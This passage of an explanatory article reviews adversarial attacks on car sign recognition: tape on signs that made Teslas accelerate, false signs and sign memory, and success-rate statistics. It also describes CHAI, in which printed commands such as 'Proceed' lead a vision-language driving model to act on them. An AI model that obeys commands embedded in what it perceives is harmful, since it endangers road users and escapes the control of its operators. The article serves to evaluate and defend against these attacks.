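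*Off the Rails* (2026) measures the planned path itself, testing patches on several end-to-end planners with recorded drives from the NAVSIM dataset. For DiffusionDrive, the patches raised the rate of plans with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. On a single recording, the patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four planners. A random pattern also scored a 100% success rate against one of them without changing the collision rate, so the success rate alone would have been misleading. Recorded images can't show what the camera would see after the car began following a bad plan, or whether the planner would then recover.

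*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tests a driving model in a closed loop using generated images. A simulator moves the car along the model's planned path, and an image generator produces a realistic camera view from the new position. The other cars behave adversarially, but no object is altered. Testing a patch this way would require the generator to reproduce the printed pattern accurately at every distance and angle.

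## What happens when production cars are driven past altered signs?

Many new cars have traffic sign recognition, in which a camera reads road signs and the car displays the result to the driver. Makers rarely publish the networks behind it or the rules for accepting a reading, so researchers usually see only the end result, whereas in the simulated drives they could follow an error from the detector to the brakes. Between 2019 and 2025, four groups tested such systems with altered or false signs, and each fooled at least some cars. In the clearest case of a car changing its speed, a 2020 test of two older Teslas, the change happened only after the driver had pulled a lever.

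### What a tester can see from the driver's seat

Researchers attacking a known detector can use its scores to design the sign. For a production car, they have to design the sign on a different network and hope it also fools the car's. Most of the signs from 2017 and 2018 did not transfer between networks.

A production car also gives one result per approach instead of one per frame, because it either displays the wrong limit or it doesn't. This is closer to what matters for safety than the share of frames misread, but it doesn't show how close the outcome was. The driver sees the same display whether the car read the sign correctly in 200 frames or in three.

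The display can be hard to interpret too. A correct speed limit may come from the camera, a map, or the car's memory of an earlier reading. A blank display may mean the camera missed the sign, the software rejected the reading, or the car doesn't read signs of that type. Many cars don't read stop signs, the subject of the 2017 dispute, so altering one wouldn't change what those cars display. This is roughly why three of the four groups worked mainly with speed-limit signs.

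### Laps around a desert track

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, describe what they believe was the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. They worked at Harman International, a car electronics maker, and do not name the car they tested.

The team expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work on the car. To avoid printing hundreds, they first displayed about 1,500 designs on a television screen and tested photographs of the screen on a classifier they had not used to make the designs. About 100 designs fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the clean sign correctly. The team chose some of these by hand and printed them at full size.

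The researchers set up the printed signs among clean ones around a test track in the Negev desert. They drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, over several hours and in different positions in the lane, and recorded the system's output from the car's internal data network. The car reacted in four ways.

| Reaction | Counted as | What the driver gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the original limit | Failure | The correct limit |
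| Reads the limit the attacker intended | Success | A false limit |
| Does not react | Failure | No new limit |
| Freezes for about a minute | Success | No readings for the next 500 m to 1.2 km |

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those that did fooled it in almost every lap. The 40% is a share of signs, so it can't be compared with the per-frame rates from earlier tests. The team counted an attack as failed if the system didn't react to the sign, because it considered ignoring a suspicious sign a valid defence. In the stop-sign tests, the aim was to make the system miss the sign.

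The paper reports neither the number of signs nor the number of laps, so the 40% is hard to interpret. If four of ten signs succeeded, the true share could plausibly be between 12% and 74%. If twelve of thirty did, it could be between 23% and 59%. Extra laps wouldn't narrow these ranges much, because each sign gave almost the same result on every lap.

The team did not drive past the designs that failed the television screening. If all of these would also have failed on the car, only about 3% of the 1,500 designs would have worked, which is in line with the team's first guess. The true share could be higher.

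Morgulis and colleagues don't report how often the car read the clean signs correctly. That leaves some doubt about the freezes, whose cause they could not determine. A fault that recurs at the same sign lap after lap is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a count of freezes at clean signs would have been better evidence.

This test included speeds of up to 70 km/h, while the earlier comparisons, which repeated a route at different speeds, stopped at 30 km/h. The successful signs worked in almost every lap, so speed alone probably did not protect this car. However, the results are not broken down by speed, and only a few of the laps may have been fast.

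### From the display to the accelerator

A false speed limit on a display affects the car only if the driver or another system acts on it. McAfee, a computer-security company, looked for a car in which another system would do so. Its *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both of which had Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system.

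McAfee's researchers began with four stickers on a 35 mph sign, and the car displayed 85. They then removed stickers to see when the error would stop, but one short strip of black tape was still enough to cause it. The tape made one digit look more like another, a much simpler change than the computed patterns of 2017. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports Mobileye's reply that such a change can also fool human drivers. McAfee maintained that many people who saw the sign didn't notice the alteration. Settling this would require asking drivers what limit they had read as they passed.

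A misread speed limit could change the car's speed through two Tesla features. Speed Assist supplied the limit that the camera had read, and the adaptive cruise control could adopt it as the target speed if the driver tapped the lever twice while the false reading was still in force. McAfee says this seemed possible only with the first version of the cruise control.

According to McAfee, the cruise control function engaged every time the camera misread the sign. This 100% rate excludes drives in which the camera read the sign correctly, so it is not the success rate of the tape. McAfee reports that the stickers caused misreadings with a high rate of reproducibility, and refers readers to a separate table for the number of tests and their conditions.

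Accounts of how fast the cars went also differ. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph. McAfee says the driver braked well before 85 mph. *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (Stumpf, 2020) describes a car that rolls slowly with 85 on its display, then accelerates once the driver turns on the cruise control. The test ends at 50 mph. The 50 mph in the headline may come from that cut-off, or from the difference between 35 and 85.

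Reaching 50 mph in a 35 mph zone is still dangerous. With gentle braking at 3 m/s² after a half-second delay, the stopping distance rises from about 49 m to 94 m. But Stumpf points out that this cruise control also adjusts to the car in front, so the tape could not simply make a Tesla drive into stopped traffic.

Unlike most of the simulated violations, this error made the car do something it would not have done without a sign. Hiding a stop sign deprives the car of information that a map or an attentive driver can supply, whereas a false speed limit gives the cruise control a new target. The driver can still override it, as McAfee's driver did, but has to notice the acceleration first.

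### Makers' replies and newer hardware

McAfee told Tesla about the problem on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, and published its findings in February 2020. It described both companies as interested and grateful, but neither had announced plans to fix existing cars. Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions of its camera handled such cases. Mobileye said publicly that it had built the older system to assist a human driver, and that autonomous vehicles would also rely on other data, such as crowd-sourced maps. Tesla did not answer Beene's questions.

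McAfee tried the attack on a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera and could not reproduce the error, though it calls this testing "very limited". The result supports Mobileye's claim about this alteration. It is weaker evidence of how the newer camera would handle signs designed to fool it, because McAfee had developed the tape alteration by trial and error on the older camera.

Newer Teslas were unaffected by the tape because they no longer used Mobileye cameras and, according to McAfee, did not appear to read speed-limit signs at all in early 2020. Their result is therefore not evidence that sign recognition had become more robust.

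Stumpf estimates that about 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable hardware. He says Audi, Mazda, Nissan and others used EyeQ3 too, possibly in as many as 5.7 million vehicles. The 5.7 million figure is doubtful because he gets it by subtracting one company total from another, the later of which is 8.7 million in 2018. McAfee put the number of vehicles with Mobileye cameras at more than 40 million by 2020. McAfee tested only Teslas, and other makes with the same camera might behave differently, for example by displaying 85 and leaving the speed to the driver.

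Stumpf also writes that Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research group, used stickers on the ground to trick a newer Tesla into changing lanes in 2019. Morgulis and colleagues are more cautious about the same research, writing that stickers might produce a fake lane but that the laboratory had not yet shown this in real driving conditions.

### Cars that remember where a sign was

Tests of one camera in two Teslas, or of one unnamed car on a track, can't show how common the problem is. In 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues reported a much broader test. Wang also led the 2023 study of redesigned stop signs in simulated drives. UC Irvine (2025), where they did the work, calls the new study the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands. The team tried three representative attack designs, some meant to hide stop or speed-limit signs and others to make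 a car detect a sign that did not exist.

The outcome depended on the car. Some failed to detect real signs, and others detected signs that weren't there, but the attacks succeeded much less often than earlier research had suggested. A published success rate against a known network is evidently a poor predictor of how often an attack will work on a production car's camera.

The university's press release is more alarming. It presents the work as the first demonstration that stickers on signs can confuse self-driving vehicles, although Harman and McAfee had fooled production cars years before. It also leaves out the low overall success rate and lists speeding and unintended emergency braking among the possible results. Either would happen only if the car acted on the misread sign, as McAfee's Teslas did, or if the driver trusted the display.

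The team found one probable reason for the low rates, which it calls spatial memorization. Once a system with this feature recognises a sign, it stores the sign and its location on the road, and still treats the sign as present if the camera loses it. Many commercial systems have this feature, and the team thinks it may be a major factor in the results, though other differences between the cars could also have contributed.

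The trackers in the simulated drives dropped a sign after enough missed frames, which probably explains why a simulated car ran the ShapeShifter sign at 10 mph. A car with sign memory would retain the sign despite those missed frames, so the same attack would fail. To hide a sign from such a car, the attacker has to prevent recognition from the moment the sign comes into range until it is too late for the car to respond.

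The system also keeps a false sign in this memory after accepting it just once. Wang said the feature made spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

### What memory does to a success rate

Wang's team built new measures of success that include this memory, and used them to reassess earlier attacks. Some of its conclusions contradict claims in the original papers. A simplified calculation shows why the figures can change so much. Suppose a system needs only one correct frame to accept a sign and never forgets it during the approach. If an attack succeeds in each of N frames independently with probability p, then:

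chance that a real sign stays hidden = p^N

chance that the system accepts a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 26 sampled frames, as in the earlier 20 mph example, the same per-frame rate gives very different results for the two kinds of attack. The last two columns assume a stricter system that accepts a sign only after reading it in three frames in a row.

| Per-frame success rate | Real sign hidden, one frame needed | False sign accepted, one frame needed | Real sign hidden, three in a row needed | False sign accepted, three in a row needed |
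|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.1% | 74% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 50% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 13% | 87% |
| 85% | 1.5% | over 99.9% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 26% | over 99.9% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

At 50%, an attacker trying to hide a sign almost always fails, while one trying to create a sign usually succeeds. The stricter rule narrows this gap. It also protects the car from weak false signs but makes real ones easier to hide. The maker has to choose between these risks, and an outsider doesn't know which choice it made, so an 85% attack on a stop sign could hide the sign in 1.5% of approaches or in 93%.

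Errors in real video occur in runs of consecutive frames, which brings the results for the two attacks closer together. In the extreme case, where the frames of an approach either all succeed or all fail, both chances equal p and memory makes no difference. Results for real cars will fall between this case and the values in the table.

In the earlier ShapeShifter tests, the "person" sign fooled Faster R-CNN in all but one of 405 frames. That one detection would have defeated the attack in a car that accepts a sign after a single detection and remembers it. The "sports ball" sign would still have worked, because it was never detected as a stop sign in 445 frames. A car that needed two detections in a row would have missed both signs.

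The four attacks that Wei Jia's group tested on YOLO v5 from a moving vehicle might also rank differently on a car with sign memory. The false speed-limit sign had the lowest success rate, at 60.5% of frames, compared with 96.5% for the hidden sign. The false sign could well be the more reliable attack on such a car, because it needs to succeed in far fewer than 60.5% of frames, whereas hiding a sign in 96.5% of frames may still leave the car enough frames to detect it.

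The effect of an alteration that changes a sign's reading, like McAfee's tape, is harder to predict. The camera may read 35 from one distance and 85 from another, and the outcome depends on whether the system keeps the earlier reading, the later one or the most frequent one.

### When the memory spoils the test

Sign memory also makes production cars harder to test, because a result may depend on the previous drive. If a tester drives past a clean stop sign as a control and then alters it, the car may keep reporting the stored sign, so the tester counts an attack that fooled the camera as a failure. A false sign that fools the car once can stay in memory and affect later drives, making the attack look more reliable than it is.

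Following a protocol from earlier work, Ma and colleagues moved the car away from the test site after each drive and made sure its sign memory was clear before the next one. It isn't known whether the cars in the older tests had a sign memory, so those tests may not have needed these precautions. If the car on the Negev track did have one, some of its consistency from lap to lap could have come from memory instead of repeated misreadings. The same is true of McAfee's repeated tests.

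Map data causes a similar problem. On a public road, a car may display the correct speed limit from its map regardless of what the camera sees, so a correct display at an unaltered sign doesn't prove that the camera read it. Testers can check for this by first putting up a genuine sign whose limit differs from the mapped one. If the car displays the new limit, the camera has some influence on what it displays.

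### False signs on two more production cars

Ma and colleagues tested their false signs on cars from two leading brands. One of the cars couldn't read stop signs, so they mainly used designs meant to be read as a 5 km/h speed limit. On another car, they tried a "Children Crossing" sign. They drove each car past ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the design either straight ahead or off to the side. A drive counted as a success if the false sign appeared on the dashboard or the central screen.

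The overall success rate was 97%, far higher than the Irvine team's results would suggest for a typical attack. The two findings are compatible because Ma and colleagues tested only false signs, which benefit from sign memory, and used a newer design that had already worked better than three older ones on known detectors. They also tested only two brands, and success in the Irvine tests depended heavily on the brand.

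The percentage comes from a small number of drives. One failure in thirty would give 97%, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 83%. A map is unlikely to list a 5 km/h limit for a public road, so the signs themselves almost certainly caused the readings. But the test recorded only what the cars displayed, so it doesn't show whether either car would have slowed down.

### Printed commands in 2026, and incidents outside tests

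Press reports in 2026 of signs that can "hijack" self-driving cars concern research systems. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes CHAI, a method from the University of California, Santa Cruz, that places written commands such as "Proceed" in view of a driving model that can read text. The researchers tested it in simulations and on a miniature robotic car, with a model called DriveLM making the decisions. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives an attack success rate of 81.8% against DriveLM.

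These signs exploit a different weakness. The model may recognise the pedestrians and traffic signals, but it follows the written command anyway, so better detection would not solve the problem. Ismail writes that the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet. A sign-recognition system that only looks for speed limits would not act on the word "Proceed", so the 81.8% figure does not apply to the production cars in the earlier tests.

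In all of these tests, researchers set up the signs themselves. In McAfee's test, the driver slowed the car safely and nobody was hurt. Cars also misread ordinary signs, so the fact that a car sped or failed to stop would not be enough to show that a deliberately altered sign had caused an accident. Investigators would also need the sign as it was that day and a record of what the camera read.

Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, told Beene that McAfee's results showed why autonomous cars should have to pass a "vision test". Safety advocates had also asked American regulators and lawmakers to require one. Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee research group, thought it "quite improbable" that anyone would use the trick outside research before truly autonomous vehicles arrived, and hoped that manufacturers would have fixed the flaws by then. Waymo's driverless taxis were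 giving more than 150,000 rides a week by March 2025, according to UC Irvine, but none of the four groups tested one.
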